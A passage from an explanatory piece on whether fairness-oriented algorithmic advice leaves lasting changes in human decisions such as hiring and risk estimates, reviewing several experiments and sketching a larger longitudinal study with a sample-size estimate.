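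Eleven of the 49 people rejected the guidance, most often because they found its criteria unconvincing, and four wanted to follow it but did not know how. In the other group, 14 people objected to equalising selection rates. Some participants overcorrected and began to favour the group they had been biased against. Yang and colleagues suggest that lectures or role-play could help people see why fairness matters, but changing attitudes may not be enough. They describe a study at a large company where diversity training improved employees' attitudes towards women but did not lead them to select women as mentors more often.

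### What remains after the advice stops

If people only average the advice with their own judgment, the correction will not last, because without advice a is zero and the person's original gap, H, returns. It can last only if the person has changed. A recruiter who learned that a belief about women was wrong might keep that knowledge, while one who preferred to hire women would probably go back to doing so.

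None of these five experiments tested whether a correction lasted a day. Yang and colleagues measured decisions after the guidance stopped, but the whole experiment took 47 minutes on average. Daish and colleagues varied the order of their conditions, so some participants made decisions alone after seeing the charts. However, the researchers do not report comparing these participants with those who decided alone first.

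Noti and Chen found that people can learn from advice while they are still receiving it. With selectively timed advice, participants' first estimates were at least as accurate as the risk score in 62% of cases, compared with 52% for people who never saw the score. This shows better judgement relative to the score, but doesn't show that the racial gap shrank. People who always saw the score also learned to avoid estimates of zero risk, which the score never gave. They made such estimates in only 2% of cases, compared with 10.5% for people without advice, although estimates of zero had been unusually accurate.

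There is more evidence that harmful effects persist. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped receiving its advice. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations made people's decisions less fair, even after the predictions and explanations had been removed. Fair habits might also persist, but these results do not show that, because picking up a new bias may be easier than giving up an old one.

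A proper test would begin with recruiters who show a clear gender gap on two separate occasions, since a single result could be partly chance. Researchers would randomly assign them to several weeks of fair advice, fair advice with teaching, or neither. All the recruiters would then judge new candidates without advice immediately afterwards, one month later and six months later. Each test would include the same number of equally qualified women and men, and the researchers would record the direction of each gap to detect overcorrection.

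Such a study would have to be larger than the one by Yang and colleagues. If each recruiter judged 50 women and 50 men and selected half of the candidates, chance alone would make the measured gap between women's and men's selection rates vary across recruiters with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If recruiters' true gaps also had a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need about 125 recruiters per group at the last test for an 80% chance of detecting a lasting five-point reduction. If a third dropped out before then, each group would have to start with about 190.

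The last session could also include advice from a model with a known bias. Recruiters who had learned to judge candidates more fairly might resist that advice, while those who had only learned to trust the model would probably follow it more than before.
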